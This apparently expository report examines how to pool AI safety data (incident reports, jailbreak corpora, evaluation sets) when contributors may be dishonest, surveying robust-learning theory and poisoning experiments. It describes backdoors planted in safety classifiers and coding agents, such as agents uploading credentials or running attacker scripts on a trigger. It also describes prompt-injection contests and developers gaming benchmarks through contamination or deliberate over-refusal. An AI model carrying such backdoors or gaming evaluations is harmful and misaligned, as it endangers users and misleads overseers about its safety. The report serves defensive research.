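# Pooling AI Safety Data When Some Contributors May Be Untrusted

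## What is pooled, who contributes and what can go wrong

AI safety data is evidence about how AI systems fail. It includes accounts of harm they have caused, inputs that defeat their safeguards, and questions written to expose their weak points. A pool is a collection of this data from more than one organisation or person. Companies, governments, researchers and members of the public all contribute, mainly because each sees only a small part of what goes wrong.

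The operator of a pool has to rely on material that other people supplied. A source is one contributor together with everything it has submitted. It may be careful, careless, self-interested or hostile, and the operator often cannot tell which when the material arrives. An untrusted contributor is a source whose honesty or competence the operator cannot take for granted. Even a stranger with a true and important report is untrusted until somebody checks the report, so the label is not an accusation. Vetting means checking a contributor or a contribution before relying on it. Much of it depends on provenance, the record of where an item came from, who handled it and whether anyone has altered it.

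### Three kinds of pool

Incident databases collect real events in which an AI system caused harm, loss or a policy violation, so that people can count failures and avoid repeating them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) defines incidents to also include events that could have caused harm, as does the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of alleged harms. A flaw, by contrast, is a condition in an AI system that allows a violation of a safety or security policy, whether or not harm has occurred.

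Deepfake fraud shows what such a database adds. A firm that loses money to a cloned voice on the telephone knows about one theft, but the AI Incident Database had reports from many places, and in 2026 its blog described deepfake-enabled fraud as "a default business model". *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that four days later the Guardian ran a headline about fraud "on an industrial scale" and credited it to a "study". The paper includes the story partly as a warning, because a rising count can mean that each use of a technology has become more dangerous, that more people use it, or that journalists have started to pay attention, and the count alone is not enough to distinguish these.

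A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should block. Developers collect jailbreaks to test those safeguards and to train safety classifiers, models that label inputs or outputs as allowed or harmful. A false positive is a harmless item that the classifier labels as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful item that it labels as allowed.

The company Gray Swan built a large attack pool by running a public contest in indirect prompt injection, a close relative of jailbreaking in which the attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that an AI agent will read. In the contest, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models from competing developers, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well attacks carried over from one model to another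 and found strategies that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and across several model families. A laboratory that attacks only its own model cannot learn that the same attacks work on its rivals' models. The contest shows that models share vulnerabilities, but the size of the overlap is less certain because contestants could watch a strategy succeed on one model and adapt it for the next. Collected attacks also become outdated as models change, so Gray Swan has kept repeating the contest, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds as late as August 2026.

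Evaluation sets are collections of test questions with common scoring rules, used to compare models. The engineering consortium MLCommons maintains one called AILuminate, with more than 24,000 prompts in each language it supports. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller exercise built on AILuminate, which put 264 hazardous prompts to eight models, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreaks. The "resilience gap" is the share of safe responses to the plain prompts minus the share under attack. Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65% on average, a gap of 7.57 percentage points, but the gap varied widely between models. The three smallest models had a mean gap of about 21 points, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. A developer testing one model against a private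 definition of harm could not have seen this variation. Eight models are too few to settle whether size is the cause, and Maple and colleagues call that finding tentative.

The three kinds overlap in practice. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the organisers of an earlier contest picked 4,700 successful attacks from the entries and turned them into an evaluation set for 19 models. The overlap matters because a developer who trains on an attack can no longer learn much by testing on it.

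### Contributors and what they may want

Competing companies want early warning of attacks and want to learn from their rivals' failures, but they have less reason to publish their own. McGregor (2026), founder of the AI Incident Database, writes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that companies hold back because a frank written account of harm could help someone sue them. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a plan by an alliance of more than 120 organisations to let companies report AI security incidents and near misses in confidence. One security specialist quoted in the article expected near misses to be the most valuable reports, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes anonymisation, aggregation and access controls so that firms can share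 details without exposing proprietary information.

A careful company can gain from openness. In Basu's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, McGregor argues that without good government statistics, the public will blame the most responsible firm for harm done by the least responsible one. By the same logic, the least responsible firm should prefer incomplete records.

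McGregor (2026) points out in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that governments have a direct interest in records of accidents and malfunctions, because they want statistics and oversight and are also large users of AI. Their own politics can make these records harder to collect. Governments are used to collecting reports of security flaws, which is mostly uncontroversial, but collecting evidence of harm may increase the legal liability of powerful companies.

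The Gray Swan contest attracted skilled researchers with a $40,000 prize pool, but payment encourages whatever the rules reward. The open-source project curl, whose software moves data across networks, used to pay from $500 for a minor security flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, said every report was marked critical because of the top prize.

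Automated tools now write a good share of what enters some pools. These tools have no interests of their own, so the risk depends on who runs them and how closely they check the output. Stenberg credits AI tools with finding more than 100 curl bugs that other methods had missed, and says they work well when a competent person decides which findings are real. Pool operators use such tools too. For example, the OECD's incident monitor has an entry titled *AI-Generated Fake Reports Disrupt Bug Bounty Programs* (2026), with a summary marked as AI-generated.

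The remaining contributors are members of the public, who are often anonymous. CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, uses "citizen reporting" for reports from the public, journalists and watchdog groups. These people may want redress, a warning to others, attention, or revenge on a company. They are also the contributors most likely to notice harm that a developer has missed or would rather not record. Anonymity makes it difficult to ask them follow-up questions. It also makes it easy to carry out a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many contributors to gain more influence over a pool.

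### Five failures

Poisoning means submitting data designed to make any model trained on the pool misbehave. Jailbreak corpora are the most exposed because developers train safety classifiers directly on them. For example, a contributor could submit harmful requests labelled as harmless, each containing the same odd phrase. A classifier trained on them may learn to pass anything containing that phrase while otherwise working normally. A fault planted this way, which appears only when a chosen feature is present, is called a backdoor. An attacker could also submit ordinary medical questions labelled as jailbreaks, and the classifier might then start refusing patients' questions. Neither attack is likely to do much to an incident database that nobody trains on.

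A contributor games the pool by shaping submissions, or using access to the pool, to look better or to make a rival look worse. Gaming hurts evaluation sets most, because buyers and regulators compare the scores, which gives contributors a reason to cheat. The simplest method is contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data, which inflates the model's score. Maple and colleagues describe a subtler method, in which a developer trains a model to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, including harmless requests. Such a model may appear safer under attack than when it is not being attacked, so they suggest reading safety scores alongside capability scores. Incident records are open to cruder gaming. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which describes a shared record of failures by AI agents, warns of "unsupported vendor comparisons". It rules out ranking companies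 from its data because public reports do not show how much each product is used, and a company with many recorded incidents may just have many customers.

Honest mistakes do the most harm to incident databases, because entries rest on second-hand accounts and editors must decide where one event ends and another begins. Abraham and colleagues worked with 75 autonomous vehicle incidents that had generated 565 reports, so counting each report as a separate event would have overstated the total more than sevenfold. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) guards against this by requiring editors to attach each new article, lawsuit or official response to the existing event. The guide also states that the database records public allegations without establishing whether each is true.

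Classifying incidents adds errors of its own. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) sorted thousands of incidents into a common list of risks and then classified a second, independently curated set of 46. The second set reproduced only 26% of the label assignments. It was small and covered only AI agents, so some of the mismatch may come from different events rather than mistaken labels. Even so, a figure this low makes fine comparisons between categories look unreliable. A wrong label does the same damage to a classifier whether it was deliberate or accidental, so an operator cannot treat error and poisoning as wholly separate problems.

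Flooding is the arrival of more poor submissions than anyone can check. It most affects incident and flaw pools that accept reports from strangers and review them by hand. Stenberg estimates that one in six security reports to curl used to describe a real flaw, and that only one in 20 or 30 did once people began sending AI-written reports. He asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, who could return the next day under new accounts. The project ended its bug bounty in January 2026, and his early data suggested that even this "may not make much difference".

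Cybersecurity Dive (2026), covering two security conferences in August, reported that inaccurate AI-written reports poured into the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, the global catalogue of software flaws, in the first four months of 2026. After that most reports were valid, but the inaccurate ones had become so convincing that maintainers sometimes found it quicker to make the suggested fix than to work out whether the flaw existed. Volume can also overwhelm a pool when most of the material is good. The US standards agency NIST (2026), which adds severity scores and product details to CVE entries, recorded a 263% rise in submissions between 2020 and 2025. It processed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, more than in any earlier year, but still had to give up on analysing every entry.

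Leakage is the escape of pooled data. It is most serious for a jailbreak corpus, because the contents are working attacks and a developer cannot recall an open-weight model (one whose files anyone may download) to fix it. An evaluation set that leaks loses much of its value as a test, and a leaked confidential incident record may expose trade secrets or provide evidence for a lawsuit. Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible. They released each model's overall grades but withheld the attack prompts. They also withheld each model's breakdown by hazard, partly because they could not yet give it a proper margin of error.

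### Who may contribute and who may read

Open intake catches more failures and catches them sooner, because anyone who sees one can report it at once. However, the operator has to put effort into vetting that could otherwise go into analysis. Closed intake gives the operator more control, because the operator knows each source and can question or expel it, but the pool misses anything its members don't see or choose not to report.

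Who may read the pooled data is a separate choice from who may contribute. The research nonprofit MITRE (2024) launched an AI incident exchange to which anyone may submit, but only trusted members receive the anonymised data. Organisations that submit are considered for membership, which gives them a reason to contribute. Anyone can read the CVE list, but only about 530 authorised bodies may issue its identifiers, a group that OpenAI and Anthropic joined temporarily in 2026. In the contest behind *LLMail-Inject* (2025), participants agreed at sign-up that their attacks would become a public dataset. The members of the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* agreement, by contrast, exchange material among themselves.

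| | Anyone may read | Only approved parties may read |
|---|---|---|
| **Anyone may contribute** | *LLMail-Inject* attack dataset; AI Incident Database | MITRE's AI incident exchange |
| **Only approved parties may contribute** | CVE list of software flaws | Frontier Model Forum exchange |

Real pools do not fit neatly into these cells. In the Gray Swan contest, each participating laboratory received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and only the British and American government AI institutes received everything. The organisers also published 95 attacks on one open-weight model, Qwen, after finding that they did not work on any closed model. The CVE list is also more open than it looks, because the authorised bodies take reports from outsiders. The flood of reports still reached those bodies, and one of them, GitHub, had published more than 7,000 identifiers by August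 2026.

Legal compulsion can ease the trade-off in collecting data. California requires every company that tests autonomous vehicles on public roads to report its collisions, so the state knows who its contributors are and, in principle, receives reports from all of them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes this one-way reporting to an authority, which need not give the company anything in return, from sharing, in which participants both give and receive information.

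### The evidence on keeping a pool sound

Theory, experiments, measurements and institutional records all bear on whether a pool can be both useful and sound. Proofs can show what an operator can guarantee when a given share of sources lies, but they hold only under their assumptions, and few operators know what that share is. Experiments add evidence from real models trained on real data. Because researchers plant the bad items themselves, they know which items are bad and can measure the damage, but they also choose how strong the attack is and how much of the pool the attacker controls.

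Measurements of working pools show how contributors behave when nobody has scripted their behaviour. The richest measurements come from cyber defence, where companies have long exchanged indicators, which are machine-readable signs of attack such as a malicious domain or a file fingerprint. Many do so through an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), a membership body for one industry. Researchers can count how many indicators arrived and how late, but establishing how many were wrong is much harder because they have no verified record to check them against. Institutional records, such as membership rules, editorial guides and progress reports, show who may join and what the operator promised. Operators write most of these documents about themselves, so the documents are better evidence of a pool's design than of what its members shared.

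## What theory guarantees when some sources are dishonest

Theorists have studied learning from maliciously corrupted data since the 1980s. Their results depend heavily on whether the operator knows which items came from the same source. If the operator merges all contributions into one dataset and a fixed share of the items are malicious, no method can reduce the error below a certain level, however much data arrives. If the operator keeps track of sources and most of them are honest, that level falls as each source supplies more data.

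### The limit for a merged dataset

In 1993 Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved the basic limit for merged data. In their model, a learner receives labelled examples one at a time, and with probability α an adversary replaces the example with anything at all. The adversary knows the correct rule and the state of the learner's algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. The learner wants a classifier whose false positive rate and false negative rate are both below a target ε. It can be sure of getting one only if

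α < ε / (1 + ε)

If a fraction α of the items is malicious, no learner can guarantee an error rate below α / (1 − α). This limit is about 5.3% when 5% of the items are malicious and about 11.1% when 10% are.

A simplified version of the proof shows why more data doesn't help. Suppose a pool contains 900 prompts from honest contributors and 100 from an attacker. Of the honest prompts, 100 are written in a cipher and correctly labelled harmful. The attacker's 100 prompts are also in the cipher but labelled harmless. If cipher prompts were in fact harmless, honest contributors would label their 100 harmless, and the attacker could label the other 100 harmful. The pool would look exactly the same in both cases, so the data can't determine which labels are correct. A learner that picks the wrong labels misclassifies 100 of every 900 genuine prompts, or 11.1%. A pool a thousand times larger has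 the same problem, because the honest and malicious cipher prompts increase in proportion.

An attacker needs fewer malicious items to target a rarer kind of prompt. If cipher prompts made up one in a thousand genuine items, about one malicious item in a thousand would be enough to make their correct label impossible to determine. The classifier might then miss every cipher attack, though its overall error rate would barely change.

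Random mistakes are much less harmful than deliberate ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts adversarial noise with a benign kind, in which each label flips independently with some fixed probability below one half. Under benign noise, correct labels still outnumber wrong ones for every kind of prompt, so a learner with enough data can recover the truth. A pool with 20% of its labels wrong at random may therefore be more useful than one with 5% wrong on purpose. However, real annotators' mistakes are rarely spread this evenly.

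An operator also needs to keep the malicious share well below the largest tolerable share, because learning takes more examples as the gap between them, Δ, shrinks. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* proves that a learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where d measures how complex the possible rules are, so halving Δ quadruples the first term and doubles the second.

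Kearns and Li also show that a learner can tolerate far less corruption when it sees examples of only one class. This matters for jailbreak collections, which often contain only attacks. For rules of the form "harmful if all of these features are present", chosen from n yes-or-no features, the tolerable share of corrupted data falls from roughly ε, the target error, to below ε/(n − 1). With 101 features and a target error of 10%, the limit is below 0.1%. Modern safety classifiers are not simple rules of this kind, so the figure does not apply to them, but the result is a reason to pool harmless prompts alongside attacks.

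### What keeping track of sources adds

Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, asked what changes when data arrives in batches, one from each source. Their example was millions of phone users, each of whom types too little text to learn from alone, and a few of whom might want to sabotage autocorrect.

Let p be an unknown distribution over n possible outcomes, such as the shares of incidents that fall into each of n categories. Each source supplies m items, and a share α of the sources is dishonest. An honest source draws its items from a distribution that differs from p by at most η, measured by adding up the differences across all outcomes. Dishonest sources may submit anything, and may choose it after seeing all the honest data. Qiao and Valiant proved that with enough sources, an algorithm can estimate p with an error of order

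η + α/√m

"Of order" means up to a constant factor. The guarantee requires on the order of (n + m)/α² sources. The proof also requires α to be below 1/900, although Qiao and Valiant say a messier proof could relax this slightly. They also proved that no algorithm can reliably get the error below 2η + α/√(2m), even with infinitely many sources, so the formula is close to the best possible.

The √m comes from chance averaging out within a batch. Suppose that a jailbreak truly succeeds 20% of the time and each source tries it 100 times. Honest results will scatter around 20% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. A source that reports 100% is easy to spot. To pass as honest, a dishonest source has to report about 28%, and if a tenth of the sources do this, the average rises by only 0.8 points. With 10,000 attempts per source, the standard deviation shrinks to 0.4 points, and the same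 strategy raises the average by only 0.08 points.

This constraint doesn't apply to scattered bad items, because a single attempt either succeeds or fails and neither result looks odd on its own. An attacker who controls a tenth of the items in a merged pool can mark them all as successes and raise the average from 20% to 28%. In the formula, m is 1 when each source supplies only one item, so the error is again of order α. Pools that rely on one-off reports from the public therefore have this weakness.

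The first algorithms were too slow for problems with many categories or large batches. Chen, Li and Moitra looked for faster ones in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* (2019), and later work has produced efficient methods that come close to the best possible error. All of these algorithms require information about which items share a source, but not about who the source is. A pool could therefore replace contributors' names with stable codes and still use these methods, as long as each contributor gets only one code.

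Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, moved from estimating frequencies to training a classifier. In their setting, N sources each supply m labelled examples from the same distribution, and an adversary controls a share α of the sources, which must be less than half. Their method produces a classifier whose error exceeds that of the best available classifier by at most about

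1/√((1 − α)Nm) + α/√m

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The first term is the error from learning on all the honest data and nothing else. The second is the price of not knowing which sources are honest. It shrinks as each source supplies more examples, but adding more sources does nothing to it unless the dishonest share falls.

For each pair of sources, the method finds the classifier whose error rates on the two datasets differ most, and uses that difference as the distance between the sources. It keeps each source that is close to at least half of the others and trains only on those. Because most sources are honest, every source it keeps must be close to an honest one, so training on it can do little damage. Honest sources are close to one another, so they are kept too. The method does not require α in advance.

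The theorem gives an honest contributor a reason to join. With ten sources of 10,000 examples each, one of them dishonest, the formula gives about 0.0043, compared with 0.01 for a source learning only from its own data. The constants could change this comparison, but the advantage grows with the number of honest sources.

Konstantinov and colleagues also proved that the source labels are essential. If a learner merges the data first, an adversary who controls a fixed set of sources can still force an error above α/(8(1 − α)) with probability greater than 1/20, however much data there is. They also showed that even a learner that uses the source labels cannot avoid an error of order α/m. This is smaller than the α/√m that their method achieves, so exactly how much error dishonest sources can force remains unknown in general. Their analysis also ignores computing time. Finding the classifier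 that best separates two datasets would be impractical for a large neural network, so a real operator would have to approximate it.

### Averages, medians and false identities

The simplest robust method is to replace the mean with the median. Suppose nine honest sources each report a jailbreak success rate of 20% and one dishonest source reports 100%. The mean is 28%, but the median is still 20%. However, the dishonest party could register several identities and report 100% from each.

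| Identities held by the dishonest party | Mean of all reports | Median of all reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 20% |
| 8 | 58% | 20% |
| 10 | 62% | 100% |
| 12 | 66% | 100% |

The median fails without warning. Eight false identities have no effect on it, but by the tenth the dishonest party decides the answer. Every method that relies on an honest majority has this weakness. This includes the pairwise filter, because if 12 of 21 sources were false and matched each other, each would count as close to at least half of the others.

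*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave this tactic its name. The paper is about peer-to-peer systems, in which participants' computers share work or storage, and which guard against bad participants by using several computers at once. Douceur showed that without a trusted authority to confirm that each identity belongs to a different party, the attack is always possible except under unrealistic conditions.

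His argument covers the obvious defences. A system could make every identity perform a resource-intensive task, such as solving a computational puzzle, but a party with 50 times the resources of the weakest honest participant could then pass as at least 50 participants. If the system tests identities at different times, the attacker can reuse the same resources and create any number of identities. If new members need only q existing members to vouch for them, q colluding members can admit as many false identities as they like.

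Douceur's rule of thumb is that a system able to tolerate a share φ of bad identities can tolerate only a share φ/g of bad parties, where g is the number of identities each bad party can obtain. For the median, φ is one half, so if each dishonest party has twelve identities, the tolerable share of dishonest parties falls to about 4%. The rule is slightly pessimistic here, since the exact tipping point is one party in 13, or about 8%, but that is still below the one in ten in the example.

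Safety pools vary widely in how easily a contributor can create a new identity. At curl, a banned reporter needed only a new account. A computational puzzle would be a poor barrier, because it would have to be easy enough for someone with a phone and hard enough to deter a company with a data centre. A pool that admits only organisations it has checked is much better protected, because its operator acts as Douceur's trusted authority. Such a pool can still be vulnerable if one company joins through several subsidiaries. An operator could also limit the weight of any one source, but that helps only if the operator can tell when two sources are the same party.

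Once dishonest identities make up half or more of the pool, no method can identify the truth from the reports alone, because the false data could be just as consistent as the real data. Qiao and Valiant point to two partial remedies. One is to return a short list of answers, at least one of which is guaranteed to be close to the truth. *Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) studies this approach for fitting a line, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, to batches of data. The other remedy is to obtain a small amount of verified data, which can also help identify the right answer on the list. With nine honest sources and twelve false ones, the list would contain 20% and 100%, and an operator who ran the jailbreak a few dozen times could easily tell which was right.

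### Contributors who gain when others are wrong

The theorems above assume that dishonest sources will do as much damage as they can. A company that contributes to a pool is more likely to act in its own interest. It wants good data for itself, and it may also benefit if its competitors have bad data. The same situation arises in other industries where rivals exchange data, such as antivirus software.

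Dorner, Pashaliev and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing Honesty among Competitors in Collaborative Learning and Optimization*, modelled this as a game. Each of N players holds some data and wants to estimate an unknown average. The players send their own averages to a server, which publishes the mean of what it receives. Each player's reward is

(average squared error of the other players) − λ × (own squared error)

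where λ is the weight that the player puts on being right itself. A player may add random noise or a fixed bias to its message. It may also protect itself by giving extra weight to its own data.

Without further rules, players have an incentive to lie. A player that falsifies its message knows by how much, so it can correct the published mean and keep an accurate estimate for itself. As long as the others give the published mean any weight, a larger falsehood always brings a larger reward. Dorner and colleagues prove that the game has no stable outcome in which everyone's falsehoods stay finite. They also show that if players add only random noise, and no more of it than the normal scatter of honest reports, everyone's error stays of the same order as under full honesty. A crude limit on implausible values may therefore preserve much of the benefit of pooling.

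Their main proposal is a payment scheme. Each player pays C times the squared distance between its message and the mean of all messages, and the server divides each payment equally among the other players. If C is greater than 1/((N − 1)² − 1), no player can gain by being dishonest while the others are honest. With ten players, that threshold is 1/80. When everyone is honest, each player expects to receive as much as it pays. With ten players, each is better off taking part than working alone if λ is above about 0.12.

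Dorner and colleagues tested the idea by simulating joint training on handwriting from 3,597 writers and on a set of tweets. One third of the contributors could add noise to their updates. Without payments, adding noise raised their reward, but with a large enough C the most profitable amount of noise was close to zero. Replacing the mean with a median was not enough by itself, because contributors could do the same damage by adding more noise.

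The scheme depends on several assumptions that safety data may not satisfy. Players must value money and accuracy on a common scale, which is doubtful when a frank report could lead to a lawsuit. They must also expect their own data to be no more unusual than anyone else's. In the example of ten sources, nine at 20% and one at 100%, the tenth might be honest and have discovered a new attack. Expressed as fractions, its report is 0.72 from the mean and the others are 0.08 away. After redistribution, the discoverer pays about 0.51C and each of the others receives about 0.06C. A liar who sent the same report would pay the same. Dorner and colleagues warn that contributors who expect to be unusual may stay out, even though their data can be especially valuable.

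False identities damage the scheme even more. If the dishonest party reports 100% from twelve identities, the mean moves to 66%, which is further from the nine honest reports than from the false ones. Each honest source pays about 0.05C, and the dishonest party collects about 0.49C in total. Dorner and colleagues do not claim that their scheme resists collusion, and they note that a large enough group could shift the mean and reduce its own penalties.

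They also offer a version without money, in which the server sends a less accurate answer to players whose messages look suspicious. An attempt to check the proofs by computer, with help from a language model, exposed a missing assumption in this version. The penalty doesn't affect a player who ignores the server's answer, so that player can send unlimited noise. The corrected theorem applies only to players who want at least some benefit from the pool, so it offers no protection against someone who only wants to sabotage it.

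### Honest sources that differ

Most of these guarantees weaken when honest sources see different things, as they usually do in AI safety. A company that makes a coding agent and one that makes a companion chatbot will have different incidents to report. Maple and colleagues found that jailbreak success rates also differ from model to model. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (2026) notes that in federated learning, where many parties jointly train a model without handing over their data, one can also rarely assume that all batches come from the same distribution.

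Natural variation among honest sources makes dishonest ones harder to detect. Suppose the nine honest success rates are 10, 12, 15, 18, 20, 22, 25, 28 and 30%, with a median of 20%. If four dishonest sources report 100%, they raise the median to 25%, even though they are a minority of the 13. They could have the same effect by reporting 30%, which would look normal.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, show that this variation also lowers the breakdown point, the share of dishonest participants at which a method can fail completely. The breakdown point is one half when honest sources are identical, so when they differ, an honest majority may not be enough. Konstantinov and colleagues describe a related result by Qiao from 2018, for sources that see different kinds of input but agree on the correct labels. A learner can still build a good classifier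 for each honest source, but it cannot reliably build one that works for all of them. This is a serious limitation for a pool meant to train one shared safety classifier.

The most detailed recent account comes from Tian, Li and Avella Medina (2026), in *Contaminated Multi-task Learning with Heterogeneity*. They estimate d quantities at once from N sources with m items each, when a share α of the sources is corrupt. Let h be the typical distance between one source's true values and the average across all sources. They prove that no method can guarantee an error of smaller order than

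√(d/(Nm)) + √α × h + α/√m

The first and last terms shrink as each source supplies more data, but the middle term does not. It exists because the operator never sees the corrupt sources' true values, which might be unusual. If success rates typically differ by 10 percentage points between sources and a tenth of the sources are corrupt, the middle term is about 3 points, ignoring constant factors. It reflects the combined effect of variation between sources and dishonesty, so it disappears when no source is corrupt.

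A developer may care more about its own model than about the average. Tian and colleagues show that the error for that model also depends on how far the model is from the average, but never has to be of greater order than the error from using the developer's own data alone. In principle, a developer with an unusual model can join a partly corrupt pool without becoming much worse informed.

They also warn that two common defences, taking medians and scoring each source for oddness to remove the worst, can have a dishonesty term √d times larger than necessary. With 10,000 quantities, that is a factor of 100. When there are many quantities, chance alone puts every honest source some distance from the truth, each in its own direction. Dishonest sources can stay at that same distance but all lean the same way, so together they move the average even though no single one looks odd.

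Tian and colleagues' alternative examines all the sources together to find the direction in which they are more spread out than chance and normal variation would explain. It then removes one source at random, favoring those furthest out in that direction, and repeats the process until the excess spread is gone. This nearly matches the theoretical limit in many cases. However, the operator must estimate the share of sources that are corrupt, and the proof assumes that the training problem has a simple bowl shape near its solution, which large neural networks generally lack.

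Differences between sources can increase the amount of data needed even when every source is honest. In *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) prove that a learner trying to save data by exploiting what k different sources have in common needs data in proportion to k/ε², where ε is the target error, unless it treats each source separately. Under the favourable conditions they consider, learning from a single source needs data in proportion to only 1/ε. Halving the error therefore takes four times as much data when learning from the sources together, but only twice as much when learning from one.

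Rare items are harder to protect because the guarantees limit only total or average error. Suppose a tenth of the sources are dishonest and each source supplies 100 items. The dishonesty term in Qiao and Valiant's formula is then about 1%. An estimate could satisfy that guarantee while omitting a category that makes up 0.5% of incidents, even if those incidents were the most dangerous. Filters make such omissions more likely. For example, a rule that keeps only sources resembling half of the others may discard data from the first laboratory to find a new type of jailbreak, because no other laboratory has similar data.

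None of these theorems can establish whether a single incident report is true, because they apply to comparisons of many measurements of the same thing, and a new incident may have only one witness. Agreement between sources can support an estimated success rate or a trained classifier, but for an isolated report the operator has to examine the evidence behind it.

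## Experiments that poison safety training data

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents can plant a backdoor in a language model, and that this number hardly changes with the size of the model or its training set. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the data, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

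The team trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They gave each model about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter, so the largest received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set to create a crude backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models in total, with three repeats of each combination and extra runs on half or double the usual amount of text.

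The researchers measured the attack's success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant visibly garbled output. The increase passed 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. In the test closest to safety data, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean ones as with 1,000. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well as an unpoisoned one on standard tests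 of ability, so those tests would not have revealed the fault. The team got similar results with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

These results are compatible with Kearns and Li's limit for merged data, which is expressed as a share of the data. Their limit applies to a classifier's total error, whereas a backdoor affects only inputs that contain the trigger. If honest contributors never use the trigger phrase, their items don't contradict the poisoned ones, however many they contribute. The attacker then needs only enough examples for the model to learn to associate the trigger with the attacker's chosen behavior.

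Growth protects a pool less if an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned items rather than a fixed percentage. If an attack needed 1% of the data, the attacker would need 100 items in a pool of 10,000 but 10,000 items in a pool of a million. If the attack needs 250 items at either size, growth only makes them harder to find. An operator who checks 1,000 random items would expect to see 25 of the 250 in the smaller pool, but would have only about a 22% chance of seeing even one in the larger pool.

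Limits on each source can fail in the same way. Capping each source at 0.1% of the pool allows it 10 items in the smaller pool and 1,000 in the larger, four times what the attack needs. A fixed limit on the number of items would not loosen as the pool grows, but a contributor with several identities could still get around it.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a side experiment with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. They also tested only simple behaviours, and left open whether more complex ones would need more poisoned data.

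### More complex behaviour

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a more complex behaviour in an agent that carries out software tasks by issuing commands. Once the date reached a chosen year, the agent was meant to upload the user's credentials while doing the requested work. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted a run as successful if the backdoor fired on at least 90% of triggered requests.

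The attack never succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations, even when they made up nearly half the data, but success became common at about 1,000. Success showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data, which supports the idea that the number of poisoned conversations matters rather than their share. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning test. The higher threshold also means that 250 is not a universal figure, although the two teams poisoned different stages of training, so their numbers are not directly comparable.

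Near the threshold, the attack's success depended on chance. Four runs with the same data and different random seeds had almost identical training losses, but attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%, so a developer monitoring the losses would have had no warning.

Backdoors were more likely to fire on ordinary requests when clean data was scarce. When poisoned conversations outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 successful backdoors fired on more than 2% of ordinary requests, compared with 5 of 36 otherwise. A very small pool may therefore have some protection, since an attacker might have to supply most of the data, which would make the backdoor easier to notice.

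### Whether backdoors survive later training

Developers first pretrain a model on general text, which is the longest stage of training. They then usually fine-tune it on example answers and train it on preferences, which are pairs of answers with the better one marked. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned the pretraining data and kept all later training stages clean. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The backdoor was meant to make a command-line agent download and run an attacker's script. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each test request and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the malicious command.

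By that generous measure, with the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model was 92.0% after fine-tuning and 92.7% after all the later stages, so preference training and reinforcement learning did essentially nothing to reduce it. With the other kind of trigger, the final rate was 10.5%. The agents almost never issued the command without a trigger, and poisoning did not reduce their measured abilities.

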